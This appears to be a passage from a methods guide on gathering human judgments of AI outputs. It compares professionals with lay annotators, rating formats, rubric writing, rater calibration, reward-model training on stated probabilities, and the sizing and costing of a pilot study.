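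The 27% is worrying for anyone who uses error marks to compare systems. When two systems made the same mistake, translators who saw one translation at a time usually penalised only one of them. Seeing both translations together fixed much of this. It also raised the number of major accuracy errors they marked in the Chinese–English texts from 2,120 to 3,027. Some of the additional errors had already been marked under a different label, but in a sample of 50 passages many were errors the translators had previously missed. Evidently, a correct phrase in one translation can help translators notice a wrong one in the other. In the English–German texts, the number of major accuracy errors marked hardly changed.

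All three formats ranked the systems almost identically, so choosing the better translation is enough when a team wants a ranking. Marking errors side by side works better when the team needs to know what went wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar combination for legal work, in which lawyers would use a rubric as a guide while they compare.

The translators marked translations one at a time in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so practice or some memory of the texts may have contributed to the improvement. Song and colleagues also suggest that side-by-side formats might help crowdworkers more than professionals, but they did not test this.

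### Who should write the criteria

Professionals and laypeople write different rubrics. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria for answers in their field. Ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian or tutor did the same, as did five language models. Each first wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised or added to them after seeing three answers.

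The dietitians set precise criteria, with one requiring recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt, for instance by requiring "clear, actionable dietary advice" for a patient with Crohn's disease.

Seeing the answers changed what people asked for. The table gives the average number of criteria on four subjects in the nutrition tasks.

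| Subject of the criterion | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

No lay user wrote a criterion about whether the diet was safe. The dietitians wrote nothing about understandable wording until they had seen some answers, but it then became one of their main concerns. A rubric that professionals write in advance may therefore miss problems they would notice in a real answer.

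Writing criteria only after reading answers is also risky, because people start to ask for whatever the answers already contain. The dietitians wrote far fewer criteria about follow-up questions in the second round, possibly because the answers had drawn their attention elsewhere. The models were especially prone to this. One model produced a criterion calling for an explanation of the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted to keep out of the answer.

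Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend working in stages. For a chatbot that gives dietary advice, it might go like this:

1. Dietitians write criteria from the prompts alone, while no answer can influence them.
2. Lay users read some answers and add criteria about what they find confusing or hard to use.
3. A language model proposes routine checks, such as whether the answer does everything the prompt asked.
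4. The dietitians read a few answers, add criteria for errors that the list misses, and settle contradictions.

The study examined only the criteria, not whether a staged rubric leads to better scores. It was also small and used models from 2024 with minimal instructions. Hwang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people always write the better rubric. Their experts compared three rubrics for the same question. The one that a language model assembled by pooling points from several reports won 70% of its comparisons, while the one written by people won 28%. But the experts judged how complete and usable the rubrics looked, and a long, thorough rubric can still fail to separate good answers from mediocre ones, as the legal rubrics did.

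Some criteria also let laypeople use a professional's knowledge. Anyone who can read a food label can check whether a cereal has less than 20% of the daily value for sugar. Without that threshold, a layperson would need a second answer for comparison. A criterion such as "states the legal exception correctly" doesn't help laypeople, because applying it takes the same knowledge as writing it. A team could have professionals write the whole rubric, give lay annotators the criteria that need only careful reading, and keep the rest for the professionals. Before relying on the lay scores, the team should have a professional score some of the same answers and compare the scores for each criterion.

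## Asking for probabilities and confidence

When a lay annotator ticks a criterion such as "states the legal exception correctly", the tick doesn't show whether they knew the law or guessed. A simple choice between two answers has the same problem. Also asking for a probability should separate guesses from firm judgments, and the team can later check those probabilities against the truth. This helps only if raters can estimate their own uncertainty reasonably well, which many professionals can't.

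### Scoring a stated probability

A well-calibrated rater is right as often as their stated probabilities imply. A rater is overconfident if their average stated probability is higher than the share of judgments they get right.

Calibration alone isn't very useful. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can say 0.5 for every pair of medical answers and be perfectly calibrated if the first answer is better half the time. Such a rater has no resolution, the degree to which a person's high and low probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

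The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For each claim, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and square it, then average the results. Lower is better, and saying 0.5 every time earns 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Suppose a pharmacist and a lay annotator judge the same 200 pairs of answers about drug interactions, and answer A is better in half of them. The pharmacist gives a 0.99 probability that A is better for 100 pairs and 0.01 for the rest, but A is better in 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. The lay annotator gives 0.65 for 100 pairs and 0.35 for the rest, and A is better in exactly 65% and 35% of them, respectively.

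| | Pharmacist | Lay annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the better answer | 75% | 65% |
| Calibration error | (0.99 − 0.75)² = 0.0576 | 0 |
| Resolution | (0.75 − 0.5)² = 0.0625 | (0.65 − 0.5)² = 0.0225 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.228 |

The pharmacist knows more than the lay annotator but gets a worse Brier score, barely better than that of someone who says 0.5 every time. Hiring the lay annotator instead would still be a mistake. The team can improve the pharmacist's score to 0.188 by replacing each 0.99 with 0.75 and each 0.01 with 0.25, but no such adjustment can add to the lay annotator's knowledge. A team that compares raters by Brier score should therefore look at resolution separately.

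Raters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. A rater who believes that a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty, and lower is better. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The property matters if the team pays raters by their results, because scores without it can make exaggeration profitable.

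### What expertise adds

In the example, the professional is the overconfident one, but real professionals are often about as overconfident as everyone else. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) showed this with 43 IT professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone answered 40 questions, half about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design keeps differences in age or general education from being mistaken for effects of expertise.

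For each of 40 questions, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. They knew that about four of their ranges should miss it. The table shows how many ranges contained the true value.

| | Experts | Novices | How the experts' intervals differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, such as the share of students who were graduates | 44% | 41% | Better centred and narrower |
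| Quantities, such as the number of personal computers shipped | 43% | 36% | Better centred, but no narrower |

On the percentage questions, the experts' guesses were closer to the truth, so their ranges should have contained the true answer more often. But their ranges were also narrower, which roughly cancelled this advantage. The remaining difference of 3 points was not statistically significant.

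The experts had an advantage over the students on quantities, but McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is an exception caused by the size of the numbers. The true values averaged more than 27 billion for the IT questions and about 12,000 for the university questions, and students may have struggled to make their ranges wide enough for billions.

A narrow interval that just misses the true value can be more useful than a wide one that contains it. If a house sells for $525,000, an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 helps a buyer more than one of $200,000 to $800,000. So the experts were worth consulting, though people tend to trust them for the wrong reason. When the researchers described the percentage questions to another 136 students, the students expected experts' intervals to contain the true value 75% of the time and novices' intervals 48%. A team that hires professionals may likewise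 expect better calibration than it will get.

Experts are sometimes clearly better calibrated than laypeople. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* asked 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople for 75% intervals on four questions. A calibrated person's intervals would contain the correct answer to three of the four questions on average. The experts averaged 1.82 and the laypeople 0.49. Laypeople who were good with numbers averaged only 0.68, so numeracy explains little of the gap. A pandemic, like the IT industry, involves numbers on a scale that outsiders rarely handle.

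*The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* compared experienced nurses with students in a realistic simulation, and clinical experience made no difference. Both groups had a median calibration score of 0.048, nearly the same resolution (0.192 for the nurses and 0.198 for the students), and confidence ratings that were too extreme. Among the 76 participants in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, neither academic title nor earlier work as an expert adviser made a clear difference to calibration, although people who had published at least one report or paper did somewhat better.

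### Weather forecasters and physicians

A few professions are very well calibrated. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when American meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. People in general are right only about 70% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure.

Forecasters can be precise as well as calibrated. In *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1975) collected temperature forecasts from nine forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee. Intervals that should have contained the temperature half the time did so 45.5% of the time in Denver and 53.9% in Milwaukee. The Denver intervals averaged 6.2°F wide, compared with 14.8°F for intervals from historical records.

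Larrick and Feiler attribute the forecasters' success to a predictable task and good feedback, much as Shanteau's theory would. Forecasters make a prediction every day, find out within about 24 hours whether it rained, and do this for years. An emergency physician also makes many predictions, but learns much less from them:

- The physician sees how the patient does at first, but often not what happens in the following months.
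- Later treatment and the patient's own behavior affect the outcome, so it says little about whether the first diagnosis was right.
- The patients who come back are not typical of all those the physician treated.

Medical problems are often predictable, so the main obstacle to good calibration is getting feedback. A physician might be well calibrated about things they see confirmed the same day but badly calibrated about long-term effects.

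Learning how their predictions turned out does not always make people well calibrated. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case awaiting trial and state their chance of reaching it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Lawyers learn how their cases end, but a case may take years and its result depends on much besides the lawyer's judgment, so even a long career provides few clear lessons.

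People who label model outputs usually get less feedback than any of these professionals. They pick an answer and never hear whether its advice would have harmed someone. Larrick and Feiler note that people can greatly overrate their own performance when they get no feedback, and that they do this less when they expect prompt, accurate feedback. A team could provide such feedback by mixing in pairs with known answers and immediately showing raters whether they chose correctly.

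In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found some evidence that training improves people's calibration, even when it lasts only three sessions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, so a short test could identify people who don't need the sessions.

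### How the wording changes the answer

The form of the question affects how overconfident people appear. People who are 90% sure of a prediction are right about 70% of the time, but their 90% intervals typically contain the truth only 30% to 60% of the time. Part of the reason is that guessing between two options is right half the time, so a rater who knows nothing and claims 90% confidence is off by 40 points, while a bad interval can miss every time. These figures summarise many studies and don't compare experts with novices, but they are a reason to ask for a choice where possible. If a model's answer says that a drug causes dizziness in 5% of patients, "is the true figure above or below 10%, and how sure are you?" is probably a safer question than "give a range".

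When a team does need a range, it can fix the probability and let the rater choose the range, or fix the range and ask for its probability. Murphy and Winkler had five forecasters choose ranges to fit set probabilities and the other four assign probabilities to ranges of set width.

| Question | Probability | Contained the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the range, Denver | 50% and 75% | 45.5% and 73.5% |
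| Choose the range, Milwaukee | 50% and 75% | 53.9% and 79.4% |
| Choose the probability, Denver | 60% and 80% | 46% and 66% |
| Choose the probability, Milwaukee | 47% and 72% | 40% and 66% |

The forecasters who chose the range were better calibrated. However, only two or three people at each office used each format, so individual habits could account for this, and no novices took part. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which Teigen and Jørgensen found the opposite. Their participants were less overconfident when they could assign their own confidence to an interval. The best wording may depend on expertise, but the tasks also differed. The forecasters built their ranges step by step from a middle value, which may have helped them.

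Another approach adds a question about confidence at the end. In the four-step format that Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, a rater answers these questions in order:

1. What is the lowest the value could realistically be?
2. What is the highest it could realistically be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures?

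The older three-step format leaves out the last question and sets the confidence level in advance. In three studies that tested only experts in health or ecology (21, 24 and 34 people), 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which Speirs-Bridge and colleagues describe as a substantial improvement on earlier research. The four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-step format, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 1.18.

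Mandel and colleagues tested members of the public, but varied only whether participants gave their best guess before or after the interval. The order had no significant effect on accuracy in eight of nine tests and did not affect calibration. Thinking about the extremes first therefore seems to matter little for laypeople. The experiment does not show whether laypeople benefit from stating their own confidence level.

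The four-step format also makes answers harder to compare, because every interval can have a different confidence level. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* points out that converting the intervals to a common level adds noise. Suppose a rater's best guess is 50 and they are 60% confident in a range of 40 to 60. Stretching the range in proportion to the confidence gives an 80% interval of about 37 to 63, while assuming a bell curve gives about 35 to 65.

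### Percentages and natural frequencies

Raters also have to interpret probabilities that appear in the text they are judging. Suppose a model tells someone who has just tested positive for COVID-19 that they almost certainly have it, because the test detects 80% of infections and is negative for 98% of uninfected people. To check this answer, a rater needs to know how common the disease is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) takes these figures from Germany's public health institute. A positive result means a 2% chance of infection if 0.05% of people are infected, and an 81.6% chance if 10% are.

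The reason is much easier to see with natural frequencies, which are counts of people:

- Out of 10,000 people, 5 are infected, and 4 of them test positive.
- Of the 9,995 who are not infected, about 200 also test positive.
- So 4 of about 204 people with a positive test are infected, or 2%.

In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 German physicians four diagnostic problems, stated either in probabilities or in natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports a similar study with medical students. *Why Do We Make Statistics Harder Than They Need To Be?*, an interview with the researcher Patrick Weber, cites a 2017 meta-analysis on people in general.

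| | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 10% | 46% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| People in general | 4% | 24% |

The physicians and medical students gained more than people in general, but the problems differed, so we can't conclude from the table that expertise increases the benefit. The format did matter more than a medical career, since physicians working with percentages did far worse than students working with frequencies. Training can also help. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that the share of 160 gynaecologists who solved a mammogram problem rose from 21% to 87% after they learned to translate percentages into frequencies.

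Hefter and colleagues compared 30 physicians with 56 psychology and medical students on eight problems that used only percentages. After each problem, participants rated their certainty from 0 to 4. They gained that many points for a correct answer and lost that many for a wrong one, so a negative average means that confident errors outweighed confident correct answers. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, which was not a significant difference. The 19 senior physicians and specialists averaged −0.15 and the 11 resident physicians −1.24, a significant difference, though the groups were small. Physicians with a misconception might confidently approve a model's answer that contains the same error.

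That score suits a study of misconceptions, but a team should not pay raters by it because it isn't a proper scoring rule. A rater with a 0.7 chance of being right expects to gain 0.4 points for every point of certainty they claim, so they score best on average by always claiming the maximum.

### Three questions about a pair of answers

A team collecting preference data has to decide what the probability refers to. "How likely is it that A is better?", "How much better is A?" and "How sure are you?" seem similar, but a careful rater may answer them differently.

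| Pair of answers | How likely is A better? | How much better is it? | How sure are you? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, except that B has a typo | 0.97 | Barely | Very |
| One gives a safe dose and the other a dangerous one, but the rater can't tell which | 0.5 | Can't say, though one is much better | Not at all |
| The same advice as a list and as a paragraph, with users evenly divided between them | 0.5 that a random user prefers A | About the same | Very sure that users are divided |

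The last two rows show the same probability for different reasons. The rater who can't identify the safe dose needs a pharmacist's help, while more expertise wouldn't settle which layout users prefer.

Confusing how likely an answer is to be better with how much better it is can also distort training. In the Bradley-Terry model, a higher probability always means a bigger gap between the answers' scores. A probability of 0.97 for the pair with the typo becomes a gap of 3.5, while 90% confidence about which of two doses is safe becomes a gap of only 2.2, even though the dose matters far more. A team that cares about harm should ask raters separately how much better the answer is.

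Raters can quickly answer "How sure are you?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team can check whether they are right more often when they say 5 than when they say 2. But the team can't check their calibration, because 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. A question that asks for a probability must be about something that can turn out true or false, such as "What is the chance that most of a panel of pharmacists would choose A?" Both lay annotators and pharmacists can answer this question.

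None of the preference datasets described so far include probabilities from raters. HelpSteer3-Preference and MultiPref recorded how strongly raters preferred an answer, which is closer to the second question. Very few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, compare probabilities from domain professionals and lay annotators on the same model outputs. Predictions about how the two groups would differ therefore rely on evidence from forecasts, general questions and medical puzzles.

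### What a stated 0.7 does in training

A reward model can learn from probabilities with a small change to the usual penalty. Let $s$ be the rater's stated probability that A is better and $P$ the probability that the reward model gives to the same event. The penalty for the pair is

$$-s \ln P - (1-s)\ln(1-P)$$

With a bare choice of A, $s$ is 1 and this becomes the ordinary penalty, $-\ln P$. It keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so a single choice always pushes the scores further apart. With $s = 0.7$, the penalty is lowest at $P = 0.7$, a gap of 0.85. If the model already gives A a probability of 0.8, a bare choice of A would push it higher, but a stated 0.7 pulls it back. (Multiplying the penalty by the strength of the preference, as Wang and colleagues did, makes a pair count for more but doesn't change where its penalty is lowest.)

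Now suppose that when this rater says 0.7, they are right only 55% of the time. The gap should then be 0.20, so a reward model that copies the rater makes it four times too large. Its average penalty against the truth is

$$-0.55 \ln 0.7 - 0.45 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.74$$

A model that gave every pair 0.5 would do better, with a log loss of 0.69. The rater's probabilities contain some information, but they are so overconfident that using them uncorrected is worse than ignoring them.

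Asking for probabilities can limit the damage from a shared or consistent bias, even when the rater is overconfident. Suppose a rater always gives the friendlier answer a 0.7 probability of being better, when it is better 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to value friendliness too highly. It would be worse to ask only which answer is better, because the rater would pick the friendlier one every time and the model would have no reason to stop increasing that answer's score.

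If the mistakes follow no pattern, probabilities can weaken the signal instead. Suppose the model can recognise the better answers from features the rater overlooked. The rater gives those answers a probability of 0.7 in 55% of cases and 0.3 in the other 45%, an average of 0.52. Choices alone would have averaged 0.55. Both averages favour the better answers, but the model would need more data to learn this from the probabilities.

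### Correcting a rater's probabilities

If a rater is consistently overconfident, the team can adjust the rater's probabilities before training. The simplest method is to give the rater test pairs with known answers, group the pairs by stated probability, and replace each probability with the share the rater got right in that group, so a stated 0.7 might become 0.55.

Checking a rater's calibration takes many test pairs. If a rater said 0.7 for 40 pairs and was right on 22 of them, the observed rate is 55%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so the rater might be perfectly calibrated. With 160 pairs at 0.7 and the same observed rate, the range narrows to between 47% and 63%, but few teams can collect that many pairs for every probability a rater might use.

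A curve can use all the answers together. One option is to convert each stated probability $s$ to log-odds, multiply by a single number $k$, and convert back:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = k \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $s'$ is the corrected probability. A $k$ below 1 moves every answer towards 0.5. A rater whose 0.7 should be 0.55 has a $k$ of about 0.24, which would also turn 0.9 into 0.63 and the overconfident pharmacist's 0.99 into 0.75. The curve fits only if the rater exaggerates in the same way across the scale, so the team should check it against the raw results. For intervals, *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a statistical model that corrects experts' ranges, which tend to be too narrow.

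The test pairs should resemble the raters' ordinary work. Researchers disagree about how much of the overconfidence in psychology experiments comes from an excess of trick questions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration and the coherence of subjective probability judgments* reports that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when experimenters draw questions at random from real life. A test full of subtle planted errors shows which raters can spot them, but it could make a well-calibrated rater look overconfident, and the team would then correct probabilities that were already right.

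Correcting a rater's stated probabilities can't improve their resolution. If a lay annotator is right 55% of the time whether they say 0.6 or 0.95, every answer should be corrected to 0.55, and the probability adds nothing to the choice. If a professional is right 55% of the time when they say 0.6 and 80% of the time when they say 0.95, their corrected probabilities are still informative. Each rater therefore needs their own test, and probably a new one when the subject changes, because the benefits of calibration training did not always carry over to other tasks.

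## Testing raters and formats together in a pilot

A team can use items with known answers to check how well calibrated a rater is, and also to decide whom to hire and what to ask them. In a crossed pilot, two kinds of rater judge the same items in two or more formats, so the team can see whether the best format depends on the kind of rater.

Suppose a team needs labels for answers about medicines. It has to choose between pharmacists and lay annotators, and between comparisons and rubric scores, which makes four combinations to test.

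### Setting up the pilot

1. *Write pairs with a known better answer.* Plant one error in copies of 120 sound answers, as in the test for choosing raters. Half of the errors should take a pharmacist's knowledge to see, such as a missed drug interaction. Anyone should be able to spot the other half, such as an answer that ignores part of the question.
2. *Avoid pairs that are too easy.* If everyone gets 95% right, the formats have no room to differ. Yang and colleagues tried ways of producing legal documents that let a language model pick the better one up to 90% of the time, but settled on one where it managed only 67% to 69%.
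3. *Balance length and style.* For both types of error, the better answer should be the longer one in half of the pairs and the friendlier one in half. Otherwise the team may need a second study to separate quality from length, as happened with the lawyers.
4. *Share out the pairs.* Each rater compares 30 pairs and scores 30 different pairs with the rubric, since remembering a pair would help them the second time. Across the pilot, every pair goes through all four combinations.
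5. *Randomise the order.* Shuffle the pairs for each rater and vary which answer comes first. Half of the raters start with comparisons and half with the rubric.
6. *Repeat a few pairs and record who gave each label.* Bring back three early pairs near the end of each format to see whether raters label them the same way again. Leave the repeats out of the accuracy figures.

Raters should finish one format before starting the other. Yang and colleagues alternated formats from task to task, which spreads fatigue evenly. But if one format shows a single answer at a time, alternating lets raters learn the usual range of quality from the comparisons and use it in their scores. For the same reason, the two answers in a pair should appear far apart during rubric scoring. The team can also check whether raters who began with the rubric got similar results to those who did 30 comparisons first.

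Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their field but did not let them skip a format. This rule is sensible because raters who dislike rubrics would otherwise drop out of the rubric half, leaving only those who like them.

### Turning every label into a choice

To put all the formats on one scale, the team can turn each label into the choice it implies.

| Format | Label | Implied choice |
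|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "B is slightly better" | B |
| Rating | A: 4; B: 3 | A |
| Rating | A: 4; B: 4 | Tie |
| Rubric | A: −3; B: −8 | A |
| Probability that A is better | 0.55 | A |
| Probability that A is better | 0.5 | Tie |

Both scores must come from the same rater, because a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4. The team should also use the raw rubric totals, because rounding negative totals up to zero would turn the −3 and −8 in the table into a tie.

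How ties are counted can determine which format appears more accurate. Suppose raters who must choose between two answers pick the better one in 68% of pairs. When they rate each answer instead, they score the better one higher in 50% of pairs, lower in 20% and equal in 30%.

| | Ties count as half | Ties dropped | Ties count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Rating | 65% | 71% | 50% |

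Counting a tie as half is the fairest rule for most pilots, and Yang and colleagues used it. Raters get the score they would expect from tossing a coin on every tie, which is in effect what a forced choice makes them do. Dropping ties gives an advantage to a format that lets raters avoid the hard pairs.

Bansal and colleagues also converted ratings into choices, and they counted a mismatch whenever one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Because their disagreement rate of about 60% includes these cases, the two formats picked opposite winners less often than that.

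In a pilot with planted errors, a tie has a simple explanation: the rater missed the error or didn't think it mattered. Ties are harder to interpret on public websites where users vote between two anonymous models, and where 30% to 40% of votes are draws. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws were about 35% more likely when the question was very easy or highly objective, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions.

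A team that wants scores from data with many ties can also add ties to the Bradley-Terry model. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) describes a version by Rao and Kupper with one extra number, $\theta$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}$$

If $\theta$ is 1, there are no ties and this is the ordinary model. If $\theta$ is 2, two equally good answers each win a third of the time and tie the other third. If A's score is instead 1.5 higher than B's, A wins 69% of the time, B wins 10% and the other 21% are ties.

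Implied choices omit some of the information a format can collect. A probability of 0.55 counts the same as one of 0.98, and low ratings for both answers no longer show that both are bad. A team that needs this information should measure it separately.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports something like half of a crossed pilot, because it tested two formats but only with professionals. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). The experts gave twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the rankings from comparisons still agreed more when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

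Comparisons also ordered paintings from the high, medium and low tiers more accurately, at 92% versus 86%. The experts had agreed on these tiers in discussion, so the tiers are not a fully independent standard. No laypeople took part, so the study can't show whether they would have gained more or less than experts from comparing.

### The length of the rating scale

A rating from 0 to 5 and a rating from 0 to 100 should count as different formats. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from tests on subjects such as toxicity, summaries and chatbot answers. Six language models also scored them.

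| Scale | Reliability of the 12 students' average | Implied reliability of one student | Agreement between students and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The scales look interchangeable in the first column of results because averaging 12 people's ratings hides most of their differences. The scale matters more in the next column, which uses a standard formula to estimate the results for a single rater, a case closer to what most preference datasets have.

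Other scales did better than 0 to 5 on some tasks. For chatbot answers, students and models agreed most on the 0 to 10 scale (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5), and for judging whether two sentences mean the same, they agreed most on 0 to 100. The students could use fractions on every scale, so scales that allow only whole numbers might give different results. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that language models' agreement with human labels also varied with the design of the rating scale.

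None of this shows which scale suits professionals or laypeople. A team should pick one scale for the pilot and keep it for the real work, because the pilot won't have tested any other.

### How many judgments to collect

An interaction takes far more data to detect than a simple difference. Here a "judgment" is one implied choice, so scoring both answers in a pair counts as one judgment. Suppose accuracy is about 70% and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 percentage points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

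1. A judgment that is right 70% of the time has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The accuracy of a cell (one kind of rater using one format) with $n$ judgments therefore has a variance of $0.21/n$.
2. A simple difference, such as pharmacists against laypeople using comparisons, involves two cells. Their variances add up to $0.42/n$.
3. An interaction compares the pharmacists' gain from the rubric with the laypeople's, so it involves four cells and the variance is $0.84/n$.
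4. To have an 80% chance of detection, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. (This is 1.96 for the 5% risk plus 0.84 for the 80% power.)

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{simple}} = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.42}{0.1^2} \approx 330 \qquad\qquad n_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.84}{0.1^2} \approx 660$$

Testing the interaction requires twice as many judgments per cell and twice as many cells, so the total rises from 660 to 2,640. Detecting an effect half as large, 5 points, would require four times as many judgments in each case.

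So far this treats every judgment as independent, but 30 judgments from one person tell the team less than one judgment each from 30 people. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between raters. A value of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it means that raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so that many are near 60% or 80% instead of 70%. If each rater gives $m$ judgments, the team has to multiply $n$ by

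$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.05 = 2.45$$

The 660 judgments per cell become about 1,600, which requires 54 raters giving 30 judgments each. Asking each rater for 60 judgments would only reduce this to 44 raters, so recruiting more people is better than giving the same people more work.

If each person used only one format, four cells would take 216 people. Having everyone use both formats cuts this to 108, and may reduce it further because a rater's general skill cancels out when the team subtracts their accuracy in one format from their accuracy in the other. If skill carried over perfectly between formats, about 630 judgments per cell would be enough, which is 21 pharmacists and 21 laypeople. But Yang and colleagues found that lawyers varied a lot in how much comparisons helped them. That kind of variation doesn't cancel out, so it is safer to plan for close to 108 people.

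A format might also happen to suit the particular 20 pairs in the pilot, and adding raters would not reveal this. To get realistic margins of error, the team can repeatedly resample whole raters and whole pairs, rather than single judgments, and measure how much the result varies.

The team should choose the effect size for planning the pilot by asking how large an interaction would change its decision, rather than by estimating it from a smaller trial. For tests that compare two models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends estimating the effect from 30 to 100 judgments. This works poorly for an interaction, because with 50 judgments per cell the estimate has a margin of error of about 25 points. A small trial is still useful for timing the work and finding confusing instructions.

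Lee also warns that many inconclusive tests had too few judgments. A team that finds no interaction in a pilot of 200 judgments can't conclude that format and expertise are independent.

### What a correct label costs

After the pilot, the team can calculate what each combination would cost. All the numbers here are invented. Lay annotators earn $15 an hour and pharmacists $90, and the times cover both answers in a pair.

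| | Minutes per pair | Cost per pair | Accuracy | Cost per correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators, comparison | 3 | $0.75 | 60% | $1.25 |
| Lay annotators, rubric | 8 | $2.00 | 72% | $2.78 |
| Pharmacists, comparison | 2 | $3.00 | 82% | $3.66 |
| Pharmacists, rubric | 6 | $9.00 | 76% | $11.84 |

The last column is the cost per pair divided by the accuracy. Lay comparisons have the lowest ratio, but the measure is flawed because choosing by coin toss would score better than anything in the table, since it is right half the time and costs almost nothing.

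A better question is how much it costs to find out which answer is better by collecting several votes. Lee gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is how far the share of votes for one side is from 50%. If raters are right 60% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.1.

| | Votes needed | Total cost |
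|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators, comparison | 263 | $197 |
| Lay annotators, rubric | 54 | $108 |
| Pharmacists, comparison | 26 | $78 |
| Pharmacists, rubric | 39 | $351 |

Pharmacists making comparisons are now the cheapest option, because the value of a vote grows with the square of the gap between its accuracy and chance. This rule is only approximate for accuracies as high as 82%, and extra votes won't help if most laypeople make the same mistake.

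The pilot would cost about $24,000 with 54 raters of each kind, and more than 80% of that would go to the pharmacists. For comparison, Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' 242 hours at $48,500, although some of the lawyers volunteered. A team with a quarter of the money could still look for an interaction of 20 points, which takes a quarter of the judgments.

Before seeing any results, the team should write down how it will decide. The rule might be:

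- Count ties as half, and exclude only raters who fail a check that the team has described in advance.
- Consider a combination only if its 95% confidence interval for dangerous errors lies entirely above 75%.
- Among those that qualify, choose the one with the lowest cost per correct label. If none qualifies, change the instructions or the raters and test again.
- If both kinds of rater will be used, give them different formats only if the interaction's interval excludes zero and each group does better with a different format. Otherwise use whichever format does better overall.

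If the accuracies in the table were for dangerous errors, only the pharmacists' comparisons would qualify. Their rubric scores are 76% accurate, but the interval would extend down to about 73%, below the 75% minimum. The minimum also solves the coin-tossing problem, because it excludes cheap but inaccurate combinations before costs are compared. The 75% figure is a judgment about harm, so a team that labels jokes could set it lower.

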